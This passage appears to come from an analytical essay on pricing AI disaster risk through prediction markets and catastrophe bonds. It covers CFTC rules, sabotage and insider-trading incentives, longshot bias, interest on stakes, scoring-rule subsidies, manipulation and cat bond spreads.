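The last row of the table suggests a way around much of this. In the proposal's examples, a conviction or a change in airport screening is a lawful official act, even when it responds to criminal or violent conduct. A government's response to an AI disaster should count as one too. Contracts on official responses might also be informative, as well as helping to satisfy a regulator, because the most informative question in the interview study described earlier was whether an AI disaster would meet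 an ineffectual response. However, a government could fail to act because nothing had gone wrong or because it was incompetent, and the price wouldn't distinguish the two.

### Trading during the review

A review must start within ten days of a contract's listing. The CFTC sends the exchange its concerns by day 15, the exchange can answer by day 30, and the commission has until day 90 to block the contract. If it does nothing, the contract stays listed. People can keep trading during the review, because the commission can ask an exchange to suspend a contract but can't force it to. A contract on an attack within the next month could open, trade and pay out before the review ended.

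Critics of this approach include Beylin, who is quoted in DeFi Rate's *CFTC's Prediction Markets Rule Draws Scrutiny Over Public Interest Gaps* calling the old approach of banning such contracts in advance "wiser". The CFTC answers that the statute lets it judge contracts only after an exchange has submitted them. The delay is a small problem for a contract on AI disasters by 2030. The commission might close out traders' positions during a period of about three months, but after that traders could be fairly confident of keeping them.

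It's less certain that federal law settles the matter. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, ruled against Kalshi twice in 2026, according to *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026). The court held that Kalshi's sports contracts are sports bets and not swaps, the type of financial contract the CFTC regulates, which leaves Nevada free to apply its gambling laws. In September it found that two Native American tribes would probably succeed in a similar claim about betting on their land. Kalshi plans to appeal to the Supreme Court.

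Kalshi's lawyer argues that the first ruling is now moot, since the judges relied heavily on the ban that the CFTC has just repealed. That seems too hopeful, because the judges also decided that the contracts weren't swaps, and a new CFTC rule doesn't change the statute. The Third Circuit has been more favorable to federal power. In another Kalshi case that year, it wrote that Congress had put futures trading under the CFTC to end a patchwork of state rules.

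A contract on AI disasters would have a stronger legal position than one on football. The statute's definition of a swap includes contracts on events "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence", and such a consequence is much easier to show for a billion-dollar AI accident than for the result of a match. The lawsuits could still hurt an AI disaster contract indirectly. Sports made up 58% of trading on Kalshi in November 2026, so an exchange that lost its sports business might have little money to spend on anything else.

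### What the exchanges list

Kalshi is registered with the CFTC, and for most of Kalshi's existence Rule 40.11 banned contracts on war. Polymarket's main exchange is offshore and unregistered, so it could list a contract on an American invasion of Venezuela without certifying anything to the commission. The CFTC now counts as a reason for leniency the risk that blocking a popular contract may move trading abroad, where it can't supervise the exchange. This argument is reasonable for contracts people already want to trade, but weaker for AI disasters, since the play-money versions have attracted so few people.

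Traders on both exchanges bet on AI as a business, including which company has the best model, what AI companies will be worth, and whether an "AI bubble" will burst. None of these contracts pays out on deaths or damage, and they shouldn't be read as a substitute for contracts that do. A bubble could burst after a terrible accident or after a year of disappointing sales, and the latter would probably delay dangerous AI. Someone who feared very powerful AI might therefore see a falling price on the bubble contract as bad news.

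Real-money contracts on other disasters exist in the United States, including Kalshi's contracts on COVID-19 cases and the hurricane contract described at the start. No trader can cause a hurricane, and one trader can do little to change a country's case numbers. But some of the people who build and run AI systems could also trade on contracts about AI disasters.

### Paying someone to cause the disaster

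Disaster contracts could give traders a reason to cause the disaster. At a price of 2 cents, $2,000 buys 100,000 contracts, which pay $100,000 if the disaster happens. The CFTC gives this incentive as a reason to block contracts on terrorism, assassination and war, and adds that publicity about such contracts could inspire copycats.

One reply is that the saboteur needs somebody to bet against. For every $2,000 on "yes" at this price, other traders must put up $98,000 on "no", and in a market with few traders a large order would push the price up long before the saboteur finished buying. Exchanges can also cap each person's stake. In the Pentagon's market, a $50 bet at 2 cents would have paid $2,500, which is little incentive for an assassination. According to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026), exchanges must also collect data on traders' identities from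 29 January 2027. This should make it harder for a saboteur to collect the winnings unnoticed.

Another reply is that the temptation already exists. If a disaster would cut a large AI company's share price by 10%, someone who had bet $10 million against the shares would make $1 million. Share markets are also far larger than any disaster contract is likely to be, so the trade would be easier to hide there.

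The evidence from war contracts is mildly reassuring, because the scandals of 2026 involve people who seem to have known about attacks that governments had already planned, not people who started a war to win a bet. But a single engineer might be able to switch off an AI system's safeguards, whereas starting a war takes a government. The comparison with shares is also limited, because most people can't bet $10 million against a company but could find $2,000.

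How a contract defines the disaster probably matters more than whether the contract exists. The CFTC is more tolerant of contracts on the result of a game than of contracts on a single player's action, because one person can't easily control the result without leaving signs. By the same logic, a contract on the total damage from AI accidents over a year is safer than one on whether a particular model will malfunction this week. But even a contract on a yearly total becomes dangerous near its threshold. If it pays at 100 deaths and the count has reached 98, two more deaths trigger the whole payout. A contract that paid a little more for each death would avoid that jump.

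A cap on stakes limits what a saboteur can win, but it also limits what an honest expert can earn from months of research on AI accidents. Paying for that research is the main reason to use real money.

Traders might also bet on "no" to hide something. The CFTC imagines people planning an attack who buy "no" so that the price falls and the authorities look elsewhere. They would lose their stake if the attack succeeded, but that might be a small cost for a well-funded group. An AI company hiding a serious fault might have a similar motive to keep the price down, and could justify the bet to itself as confidence in its product. Hanson's team studied price manipulation in the laboratory from the start.

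### Insiders and military secrets

The evidence that insiders will trade is much better. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, describes an analysis by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group. The group looked for bets of at least $2,500 at odds of 35% or less, typically from new accounts that cashed out and disappeared. Of 566 suspicious accounts, 152 had bet on military events. They won 97.2% of the time on average and made $8 million.

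Someone without inside knowledge should win such bets at most about a third of the time. If the researchers selected accounts partly because they had won, the win rate is weaker evidence than it appears, since thousands of people make unlikely bets and some get lucky. The timing is harder to attribute to luck. One account bet on US military action in Iran hours before the bombing began, and two copycats then bet $200,000 and $100,000. In April the CFTC charged an American service member with using confidential information about a military operation to trade contracts on Maduro.

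Some people think insider trading helps these markets work as intended, because a price is supposed to collect what people know and insiders know the most. Nelson wanted intelligence officers in his market for that reason. The CFTC raises two objections to contracts on war and terrorism, and an exchange that solves one problem makes the other worse. It says the public would learn little from the prices because the people who know the facts can't lawfully trade, and it also says those people might trade anyway and leak secrets.

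The case for letting insiders trade is weak for military strikes, because a price that jumps a few hours before a bombing gives the public almost no information it can use and warns the people about to be bombed. The case is considerably stronger for AI. If staff at an AI company know that a model has failed its safety tests, the public has an interest in finding out and might have months to act on the warning.

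Suppose an employee sees test results that raise their estimate of a disaster from 5% to 20%, while the contract still costs 5 cents. They have to keep quiet until they have finished buying, because a warning would push up the price. Afterwards their interest reverses. They would profit from publishing the results, since a higher price would let them sell at a gain without waiting for the disaster. So the market might delay the warning by a few days but encourage someone to give it who would otherwise have stayed silent. (It would also reward them for exaggerating.)

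US law would probably forbid most employees of AI companies from making this trade, because CFTC rules prohibit using confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Outside researchers who had found the fault themselves would have no such duty, so they could trade. The company itself can hardly misappropriate its own test results. It might want the contract as insurance against lawsuits, but then it would be paid for a disaster it could have prevented. One part of the statute describes events "beyond the control of the parties" to the contract, and a disaster caused by the company's own model would be hard to describe that way.

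Insiders can also make the price less useful by driving others away. A seller who believes the chance of a disaster is 8% might offer contracts that pay $1 for 10 cents each. Each sale to an ordinary buyer earns 2 cents on average, and each sale to someone who knows the disaster is coming loses 90 cents. One such sale for every 45 ordinary ones cancels the profit. A cautious seller will therefore ask for more than 10 cents or leave, and the price can be too high even when no insider is trading.

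On balance, a ban on trading by employees seems right for AI contracts, mainly because employees can affect the outcome. The public could get most of the benefit of their trading more simply by protecting employees who report failed tests. A jump in a contract's price from 5 cents to 15 shows only that somebody is worried, while those employees would tell people what had gone wrong.

### Betting on deaths

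The CFTC objects on moral grounds, writing that it is wrong "to profit from the potential assassination of a human being". A trader holding "yes" has a reason to hope that people die, and the victims' families may be insulted that the bet exists, even if its price is useful.

Defenders of these markets can compare them to life insurance, which pays out on deaths and which most people accept. The comparison works best for buyers whom the disaster would harm, such as a hospital that depends on a power grid run by AI, because insurers don't normally let people take out policies on strangers. For other buyers, the defence has to be that the price helps to prevent deaths. That is a good defence if governments or companies act on the price, but not if the contract merely entertains people.

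The objection is also much stronger for some contracts than others. A bet on the killing of a named person singles out a victim and might put a price on the killing, while a bet on yearly damage from AI accidents does neither. Measuring that damage in dollars would make the bet sound even more acceptable, though the same people might die.

Americans have become far more used to event contracts since 2003. People traded a record $30.8 billion of them in November 2026, according to a bank analyst quoted by Sieroty. Opposition has continued. In April, eight US senators asked the CFTC to ban all contracts on elections, war, military action, terrorism and sports, and in August, New York's city council began investigating how four companies advertise, as CBS News' *New York City probing Kalshi, Polymarket and other prediction markets* reported.

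This opposition would probably matter more than the CFTC's tests to an exchange deciding whether to list a contract on deaths caused by AI. If the exchange charged a hypothetical 1% fee and the contract drew as little trading as Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 contracts, it would earn about $80. A scandal, meanwhile, could threaten a business that handled $20.1 billion in November. An exchange therefore has little commercial reason to offer an AI disaster contract, even a lawful and useful one, unless somebody else pays.

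## How markets price unlikely events, and designs that could price them better

If somebody paid an exchange to list a contract on AI disasters, it would probably trade at a few cents. Contracts priced that low have a poor record as forecasts, and Kalshi and Polymarket have now settled enough of them for researchers to measure how inaccurate they have been.

### What cheap contracts have paid

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events between 2021 and April 2025. They kept only contracts with at least $1,000 of trading and recorded up to 11 daily prices for each, the earliest from ten days before the market closed. Buyers who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average after fees, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. If buyers of 5-cent contracts lose 60%, those contracts pay out only about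 2% of the time.

The study separates makers, who post an offer and wait, from takers, who accept one already posted. Across contracts at all prices, takers lost 31.5% on average and makers lost 9.6%. Takers get worse prices, and at the time only they paid fees, which came to about 7% of the price of a 1-cent contract. But makers also lost money on cheap contracts, so takers' worse prices and fees can't fully explain the losses on those contracts.

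Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce the pattern only by assuming that traders overestimate small chances. In their preferred version, the average belief lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. Traders would then estimate a 1% chance at 5.4% on average, and a 0.1% chance at 4.6%. The model was fitted to prices in ten-cent bands, so it is not reliable for events that rare, but it shows how a slight bias could hide a tenfold difference in risk.

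*The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, by jonbecker, analyzes 72.1 million Kalshi trades from 2021 to 2025. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, by Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), examines 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. The table gives the payout rates that their results imply at individual prices.

| Contracts | Price | How often they paid |
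|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, all | 5 cents | 4.2% |
| Kalshi, "yes" | 1 cent | about 0.6% |
| Kalshi, "no" | 1 cent | about 1.2% |
| Polymarket, all below 10 cents | about 1.2 cents on average | about 1.0% |

The 5-cent contracts in the top row lost about 16% before fees, far less than the 60% loss that Bürgi and colleagues found for cheap contracts in general. The two analyses cover different periods, and Bürgi and colleagues found some evidence that the bias was weaker in 2025. The analyses probably also weight contracts differently, since Bürgi and colleagues count a contract with $1,000 of trading as heavily as one with $1 million.

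A "yes" contract on an AI disaster would be cheap, and cheap "yes" contracts did worst. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) also found that Kalshi's traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no". The people who sell to them earn enough from these bets to cover what they lose to better-informed traders. The bias therefore helps to pay for liquidity, and an exchange that removed it might have to fund liquidity another way.

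The Polymarket results suggest that correcting for the usual bias would be difficult. Buyers who paid less than 10 cents per contract lost 19% per dollar, with a 95% confidence interval running from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave every contract equal weight, the loss was 6%. When they grouped related contracts into events and gave every event equal weight, buyers gained 4%.

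The bias also depends on the subject. Buyers of cheap contracts lost 72% of what they spent in finance, 46% in politics and 19% in technology, but appeared to make money in sports. In weather, they lost 25% by one measure and gained 25% by another. According to *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026), pooling contracts with different times left to run can also hide opposite errors. Without a set of settled AI disaster contracts, nobody knows which correction would apply to them.

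Heavier trading doesn't seem to remove the bias. On Polymarket, cheap contracts lost 29% in the quarter of the sample with the most previous trading and 4–7% in each of the other three. On Kalshi, the bias appeared in all five volume quintiles.

Suppose an exchange lists one contract a year on an AI disaster and prices each at 1%, when the true chance is 0.1% and the events are independent. It would need three to five centuries of results to show that its prices were too high. If none of the disasters happened, 299 contracts would have to resolve to rule out 1% at the usual 5% significance level. There is a one-in-four chance that at least one would happen, and the test would then fail to detect the error. A test that still works if one disaster happens would need 473 contracts, but would have a 92% chance of detecting the error.

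### Unpaid interest

A price can also be too high when every trader knows that it is. Suppose an event is impossible, and a contract on it trades at price p and settles in four years. Selling it amounts to buying "no" for 1 − p, which returns $1 at the deadline. In a bond paying 4% a year, the same money would grow to (1 − p)·1.04^4. Selling beats the bond only if

p > 1 − 1/1.04^4,

which is about 14.5%. A few enthusiasts could push the price to 14 cents, and nobody who can earn 4% elsewhere would have a reason to bring it down.

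Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, give the general rule. If money grows by a factor b before the contract settles, a trader who believes the chance is q buys only below q/b and sells only above 1 − (1 − q)/b. At 4% annual interest over four years, traders who all believe the chance is 1% will not trade at any price from about 0.9 to 15.4 cents.

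The obvious remedy is to pay interest on stakes. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reports that by February 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% and Polymarket 4%. The next table shows how high the price of an impossible event can go before someone who could earn 4% elsewhere would make more by selling.

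| Time to deadline | Stakes earn nothing | Stakes earn 3.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | 14.5 cents | 2.9 cents |
| One year | 3.8 cents | 0.7 cents |
| One month | 0.33 cents | 0.06 cents |

Interest greatly reduces the problem, but 2.9 cents is still far too high a price for a one-in-a-thousand risk. People who would otherwise hold stocks also want a return of more than 4%. If they expect stocks to return 10% a year, the four-year limit is about 20 cents even on an exchange that pays 4% interest.

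Maresca ran a simulation because too few long-term contracts have settled since the exchanges started paying interest to show whether interest improves their prices. Ten traders, each played by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, received noisy information about an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. They traded for ten rounds and then invested their remaining cash in a bond or a risky asset. Maresca ran 100 sessions for each combination of deadline (four days or two years) and interest (paid or unpaid).

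Without interest, the longer deadline added 0.72 percentage points to the average error in the price. Paying interest removed about 83% of this added error, and the share of wealth that traders put into the market rose from 17% to 62%. The remaining error of 0.12 points is small relative to a 5% chance but larger than a 0.1% chance. AI traders may be more patient or more rational than people. An extended version of the standard theory predicted an error of about six points, eight times the error in the simulation.

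Data from real traders suggest larger errors. Page and Clemen studied 1,787 markets on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, or 10.9% in politics, and the bias was stronger with more than 100 days to go. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) measured how far prices on Kalshi and Polymarket lean towards 50%. Le's average correction for Kalshi prices more than a month before settlement, applied alone, turns a price of 10 cents into a chance of about 5%, or about 2% in politics. Le left out prices below 5 cents, where a disaster contract would often trade.

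The cheapest Intrade contracts look accurate, though under the model they should be badly overpriced. Page and Clemen suspect that ordinary investors have left this part of the market to people who enjoy gambling or want to influence others through the price, but they couldn't test this explanation.

Unpaid interest also can't explain most of the losses traders make on cheap Kalshi contracts. Bürgi and colleagues looked at the last ten days before closing, when a trader gives up only about 0.1% in interest. Paying interest therefore wouldn't remove traders' tendency to overpay for small chances, but it is still worthwhile for a four-year contract on AI. Without it, the price could be off by more than ten points even if every trader were perfectly calibrated.

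Fees are a smaller fault and easier to correct. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows that a fee on winnings can pull the price away from the true probability, whereas an equal trading fee on both sides does not. But cheap Polymarket contracts lost about 21 cents per dollar even in markets with no reported fee. In a talk, *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future*, Whelan predicted that both fees and biases will decline.

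### Paying people to trade

Traders may also find nobody offering a good price. On one Kalshi inflation contract in May 2025, only $33.60 of "yes" was available at the best price. The problem is worse for unlikely events, because a seller can gain only a cent or two on each contract but lose nearly a dollar. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) found that the gap between buying and selling offers was 13–18% for the least likely tenth of contracts on Polymarket, whereas the longshot premium at racetracks is typically a few per cent of the stake. The paper attributes the wide gap mainly to the risk that sellers take, though it lacks the data to prove this.

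A sponsor can fill the gap with a market scoring rule, a formula that always quotes a price. A profile, George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, credits Hanson as the first to write in detail about subsidising markets on important topics, and he devised the best-known version, the logarithmic rule. If the market maker has sold Y "yes" contracts and N "no" contracts, the price of "yes" is

e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)).

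The sponsor chooses b, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. A trader who moves the price from p0 to p1 and then holds the contracts ends up with a profit or loss of

b·ln(p1/p0) if the event happens, and b·ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) if it doesn't.

In a market that opens at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b·ln 2, or $6,931 when b is $10,000. If the market opens at 1% with the same b, the sponsor can lose at most $101 if the event doesn't happen and $46,052 if it does. The larger loss would therefore come just after a disaster, when the sponsor might be least able to pay.

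The table shows three trades with b = $10,000. Each trader knows the true probability and moves the price to it.

| Price moves | Trader can lose | Trader gains if the event doesn't happen | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 5% | $23,026 | $6,419 | $4,946 |
| From 10% to 1% | $23,026 | $953 | $713 |
| From 1% to 0.1% | $23,026 | $90 | $67 |

All three trades cut the price by a factor of ten, so they tie up the same amount of money. In the last one, the trader buys about 23,100 "no" contracts for 99.6 cents each and expects to make $67, a return of less than 0.3%. A 4% bond would earn that much in about 27 days and $3,911 over four years, so only the top trade would be worth making in a market that paid no interest.

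Even with interest on stakes, $67 wouldn't pay for an afternoon of an expert's time. To raise the expected gain in the bottom row to $4,946, the sponsor would have to set b at about $734,000. The trader would then have to put up $1.7 million, and the sponsor could owe $3.4 million after a disaster.

The incentives are much better for someone who finds that a danger is greater than people think. If the price is 0.1% and the true probability is 1%, a trader risks only $90 for an expected gain of $141. A subsidised market would therefore reward warnings quite well but reassurance badly. When the price in such a market is 1%, a reader can be fairly confident that no well-informed trader believes the chance is 10%, but many might believe it is 0.1%.

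The laboratory evidence on thin subsidised markets is encouraging but doesn't address this weakness. In the Pentagon project's test, six traders using an automated market maker priced every combination of eight questions. This shows that a few people can produce many prices, but it provides little evidence about whether they can price the rare combinations accurately.

### Bundles and ladders

A sponsor could ask about a more likely event instead of raising the subsidy. Suppose ten kinds of AI accident are mutually exclusive and each trades at 1%. With b = $10,000 in each market, a trader who thinks each has a 0.1% chance would have to tie up about $230,000 to correct all ten prices, for an expected gain of $674. In a single market with the same b on whether any of the ten will happen, that trader would move the price from 10% to 1%, tying up about $23,000 for an expected gain of $713.

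A regulator may need to know which accident to prepare for, and couldn't learn that from the bundle. The bundle would suit a broader question, such as whether AI accidents as a whole are becoming more likely.

A ladder of severity also lets traders bet on a more likely event, since its lowest step might trade at 30 or 60 cents. But how an exchange divides the ladder can affect the prices. Page and Clemen review research on "partition dependence", people's tendency to start by giving every listed outcome the same probability and then adjust too little. Someone choosing between "disaster" and "no disaster" would start from 50% for a disaster. If the exchange split "disaster" into nine ranges of deaths, the same person would start from 90%. Later experiments found this bias in laboratory prediction markets, and there is some suggestive evidence of it in real ones.

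The Polymarket data fit this account. Cheap contracts tended to have lower returns in events with more contracts, but returns didn't fall steadily as the number of contracts rose. This tendency is why the average changed from a gain to a loss when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe averaged across contracts instead of events. An exchange could limit the problem by using few steps, and by asking about thresholds such as "at least 1,000 deaths" instead of a list of narrow ranges.

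Ladders also let an exchange reduce the cash that sellers need. If only one outcome in a list can happen, a dollar is enough to back a "yes" contract on every outcome. Polymarket offers this on some events, yet buyers of cheap contracts lost 26 cents per dollar on those events, compared with 10 cents elsewhere. This suggests that a shortage of cash isn't the main reason cheap contracts cost too much, but it doesn't show that sharing collateral makes prices worse, because the events are different.

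### Shorter deadlines

Replacing one four-year contract with a series of shorter ones lets people find out sooner whether the forecasts were any good. Le's results also suggest that prices closer to settlement need less correction. Averaged across subjects and trade sizes on Kalshi, prices leaned strongly towards 50% more than a month before settlement, but this lean had disappeared by the last hour.

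But shorter deadlines don't reduce the effect of unpaid interest as much as they seem to. A one-year contract on an impossible event can trade at up to 3.8 cents. Four such contracts in a row, all trading at that limit, imply a 14.5% chance over the four years, the same as a single four-year contract at its limit. A shorter contract has a lower limit, but the probability it measures is also lower because the event has less time to happen.

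Short deadlines can make prices less accurate on an exchange that prices contracts in whole cents, as Kalshi did in the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied. The lowest possible price is 1 cent, which implies an 11% risk over a year if every contract in a monthly series trades at that price, and 41% in a weekly series. A yearly contract could show a risk as low as 1%. For a danger of a few per cent a year, yearly contracts that pay interest seem better than monthly ones.

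### Conditional contracts

A conditional contract refunds all stakes unless a specified event happens. For example, an exchange could list a contract that pays $1 if an AI accident kills a million people, valid only if one kills at least 1,000. If traders see a 10% chance of an accident that kills at least 1,000 people and a 1% chance of one that kills a million, the contract should cost 10 cents. That price is easier to quote and think about than the 1 cent it should cost without the condition.

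The reward for correcting it hardly improves, though. A trader who believes that the larger accident has only a 0.1% chance would move the conditional price from 10% to 1%. The trade's expected gain is $713 if the smaller accident happens. Since that is only 10% likely, the expected gain today is $71, compared with $67 for the ordinary contract, and both trades tie up $23,026. Conditional contracts can therefore make a market more informative about how one event affects another, as in the interview study's question about a disaster and a failed response, but they aren't a cheap way to price the rare event itself.

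There is also little sign of demand. Asterisk reports that organisations haven't adopted the conditional questions that Metaculus tried, and that forecasters face serious technical obstacles to using them.

An exchange could instead sell a contract that pays only if both events happen. Dividing its price by the price of the contract on the smaller accident gives the conditional probability. But the combined contract would be cheaper, so longshot bias might inflate its price by a larger proportion and make escalation look too likely.

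### Trading in odds

The problem of whole-cent prices is simpler to fix. An exchange could let people trade at odds of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, or could sell a contract that pays $100, so that a price of 10 cents means a 0.1% chance. Buyers who think a disaster has a 0.1% chance could then offer what they think the contract is worth. When a contract pays $1 and prices are in whole cents, they can only offer ten times as much or nothing, which may be one reason 1-cent "yes" contracts do so badly.

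Smaller price steps don't change how much the seller has to risk. At odds of 1 in 1,000, someone must still put up $999 to win $1. Racetracks have quoted odds for generations, yet researchers documented longshot bias there as early as 1949. Quoting odds could also change people's beliefs instead of revealing them, since the public's estimates of extinction risk fell sharply when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. Smaller price steps on the usual scale would avoid that problem.

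### Pushing a low price up

Someone who wanted to frighten the public about AI could try to raise the price of a disaster contract, and a company could try to lower it. Page and Clemen review several studies, some of them experiments, that found prediction markets resisted manipulation, and another that reported successful attempts on the Iowa Electronic Markets. A model by Hanson and Oprea suggests that manipulators can even make prices more accurate, because they give other traders a reason to take the opposite side.

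That argument works only if betting against the manipulator is profitable. If a manipulator offers 10 cents for a worthless four-year contract that pays no interest, a seller puts up 90 cents and gets back $1, a return of 2.7% a year. A bond pays more, so traders have little reason to accept the offer, and the manipulator could hold the price at 10 cents for years while spending very little.

Lowering the price is much more expensive. If a company offered the same contract at 1 cent when informed traders believed the chance was 5%, they would all want to buy, since they could expect to get back five times their money. The logarithmic rule has the same imbalance. With b = $10,000, moving the price from 1% to 10% costs a manipulator at most $953, but somebody has to risk $23,026 to move it back. A low price on AI disasters is therefore harder to fake than a high one, and journalists should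 be more suspicious of a sudden rise in a quiet market than of a long period near zero.

Paying interest on stakes would help against manipulation, because it makes selling against the manipulator worthwhile. A larger subsidy would also help, because it makes the price more expensive to move. Neither would stop someone willing to lose a few thousand dollars to get a headline.

### Panels in place of markets

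Forecasters on a scored panel, such as those on Metaculus, don't tie up any money. But their reward for accuracy is no stronger than in a market, because the logarithmic market scoring rule is an ordinary logarithmic score paid in money. A forecaster who reports 1% when the true probability is 0.1% loses only 0.0067 points on average, which is the $67 in the table of trades divided by $10,000.

A sponsor can avoid this problem by paying forecasters for their time. The $6,931 that a subsidised market could lose would buy 100 hours of work at about $69 an hour, and the forecasters would have to show their reasoning. In the market, most of that money might go to people who happened to read a news story first. Reciprocal scoring could also reward careful work on questions that nobody can settle.

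Asterisk's comparison of forecasting methods gives little reason to insist on a market. Its author, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, notes that Kalshi and Polymarket haven't shown that their heavy trading makes them more accurate than earlier methods. Too few questions matched to compare them directly with Manifold and Metaculus. Markets do respond quickly to news, and outsiders with unexpected information can join without an invitation. An invited panel may overlook such people, and its members may share blind spots.

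It would make sense to split the estimate between a market and a panel. A subsidised market that pays interest could estimate the chance that AI accidents kill at least 100 people within a year, assuming that chance is at least several per cent. A panel could estimate how often an accident of that size would go on to kill a million. If the market's estimate were 10% and the panel's were one in 500, the combined estimate would be 0.02%, a fiftieth of the lowest price that a whole-cent exchange can show.

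## Catastrophe bonds and insurance as prices for large losses

Insurers already pay investors to take on the risk of rare disasters, mostly hurricanes and earthquakes, by selling catastrophe bonds. According to *Catastrophe bonds* (Polacek, 2018), the market dates from 1997 and grew out of the trouble that Hurricane Andrew caused insurers in 1992. At the end of 2025, $61.3 billion of these bonds were outstanding, the trade publication Artemis reported in its *Q4 2025 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). Professional investors set the prices and can lose a lot of money, so the bonds are a good test of what a well-funded market can reveal about unlikely disasters.

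### From hurricane to coupon

Suppose an insurer fears that a single Florida hurricane will cost it more than $1 billion (all figures here are invented). As the bond's sponsor, it sets up a separate company, which sells $100 million of three-year bonds to investors. The company puts that money, the principal, into safe assets such as US Treasury bills and holds them in trust as collateral. Each year investors receive a coupon, made up of the interest on these assets plus $6 million from the insurer. If three years pass without such a hurricane, investors get their $100 million back. If one strikes, the company gives some or all of the principal to the insurer, and investors lose that amount. Wharton's *Cat Bond Primer* (2021) describes the same arrangement. The insurer doesn't have to worry that investors won't be able to pay, because the money is already in the trust.

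The trigger is the condition under which investors lose their principal. Here it is an indemnity trigger, which depends on the insurer's actual losses. A parametric trigger depends instead on a measurement of the event, such as wind speed at a particular weather station. The NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, also lists triggers based on the whole industry's losses or on a model's estimate of the damage (NAIC 2018).

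An indemnity trigger ties payment to the insurer's actual losses, but someone has to add up the claims first, and investors have to trust the insurer's records. A parametric trigger can pay within days, but a storm with winds just below the threshold could ruin the insurer without triggering a payment. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. It also affects people who read the bond's price as a forecast, because a catastrophic loss can occur without meeting the trigger.

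### Why 6% doesn't mean 6%

The insurer's $6 million is 6% of the principal, and this percentage is the spread, the part of the coupon above the safe interest rate. For the insurer, the bond is much like buying 100 million event contracts a year at 6 cents each, so the spread can be mistaken for a 6% chance of disaster.

Sponsors of catastrophe bonds usually hire a modelling firm to estimate the expected loss, the share of principal that investors should lose in an average year. If the estimate is 2% on a $100 million bond with a 6% spread, investors expect to lose $2 million a year and receive $6 million for taking the risk. Reading the spread as the probability of loss would overstate the modelled risk threefold. The extra $4 million is mostly a risk premium, whereas the longshot bias on exchanges seems to come from buyers who overestimate small chances.

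Expected loss combines the probability of a loss with its size, so a 2% expected loss could mean a 2% chance of losing everything or a 4% chance of losing half.

The table gives actual spreads and expected losses. The figures for the whole market come from Artemis (2026), and those for cyberattack bonds sponsored by the insurer Beazley come from another Artemis article.

| Bonds | Spread | Modelled expected loss | Spread divided by expected loss |
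|---|---|---|---|
| Whole market, August 2025 | 6.07% | 2.24% | 2.7 |
| Whole market, August 2026 | 5.05% | 2.50% | 2.0 |
| Beazley's cyber bonds, 2024 | 12.25% | 1.15% | 10.7 |
| Beazley's cyber bond, 2026 series | 8.83% | 1.39% | 6.8 |

(Artemis appears to average the ratios of the separate cyber bonds, which is why the last figure isn't exactly 8.83 divided by 1.39.)

Between the first two rows, the spread fell by about a sixth while the modelled risk of the outstanding bonds rose by about a ninth. Anyone who treated the price as a forecast would have concluded, contrary to the models, that disasters were becoming less likely. Spreads kept falling and in October reached their lowest level since 2017 (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*). Sponsors had sold a record $11.3 billion of new bonds in the second quarter (Artemis, 2026, *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond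 & ILS Market Report*), so investor demand must have grown even faster than supply.

Prices tend to move the other way after a disaster. Spreads widened after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, which attracted more investors, according to GARP (2025), a risk managers' association. The ratio can also change quickly. Artemis' *Cat bond investors secured higher risk-adjusted returns in 2023 as multiple rises* reports that it averaged 5.5, 4.8, 6.9 and 3.7 for newly issued bonds in successive quarters of 2023. The danger from hurricanes surely didn't change that much within a year. A jump in the price of an AI disaster bond after an accident would therefore be hard to interpret, since investors might have learned something about AI or might just have less money and be less willing to take risks.

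### Rarer disasters, higher ratios

Bodoff and Gan (2021) point out that the ratio of spread to expected loss falls as the expected loss rises. Beazley's 2026 series shows this pattern across its three classes of bond, which have spreads of 7%, 9% and 10.5%, according to The Royal Gazette. The riskiest class has an expected loss of 2.05%, as Artemis reported, so it pays 5.1 times its expected loss. The averages in the table imply that the two safer classes have a mean expected loss of about 1.06% and a mean spread of 8%, a ratio of about 7.5.

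On a straight line through those two points, a bond with an expected loss of 0.1% would have a spread of about 5.6%, or 56 times the expected loss. Two points are far too few for a reliable estimate, but it makes sense that the multiple would be high for such an unlikely loss. Investors have to put up the whole $100 million whether the chance of losing it is 2% or 0.1%, and few would do so for an extra $100,000 a year. So the spread on a bond covering a very unlikely disaster may be almost entirely risk premium, and a large change in the disaster's probability would barely affect it.

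The modelling firm Verisk estimates in its *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) that insured property losses from natural catastrophes average $171 billion a year. Insured losses in 2025 exceeded $100 billion for the sixth year running but were below that average, which Verisk attributes to luck. It also says that the year's large California fires fell within its modelled range. These results are mildly reassuring about the models' reliability, but Verisk is assessing its own work, and annual totals mostly test how well a model handles frequent disasters.

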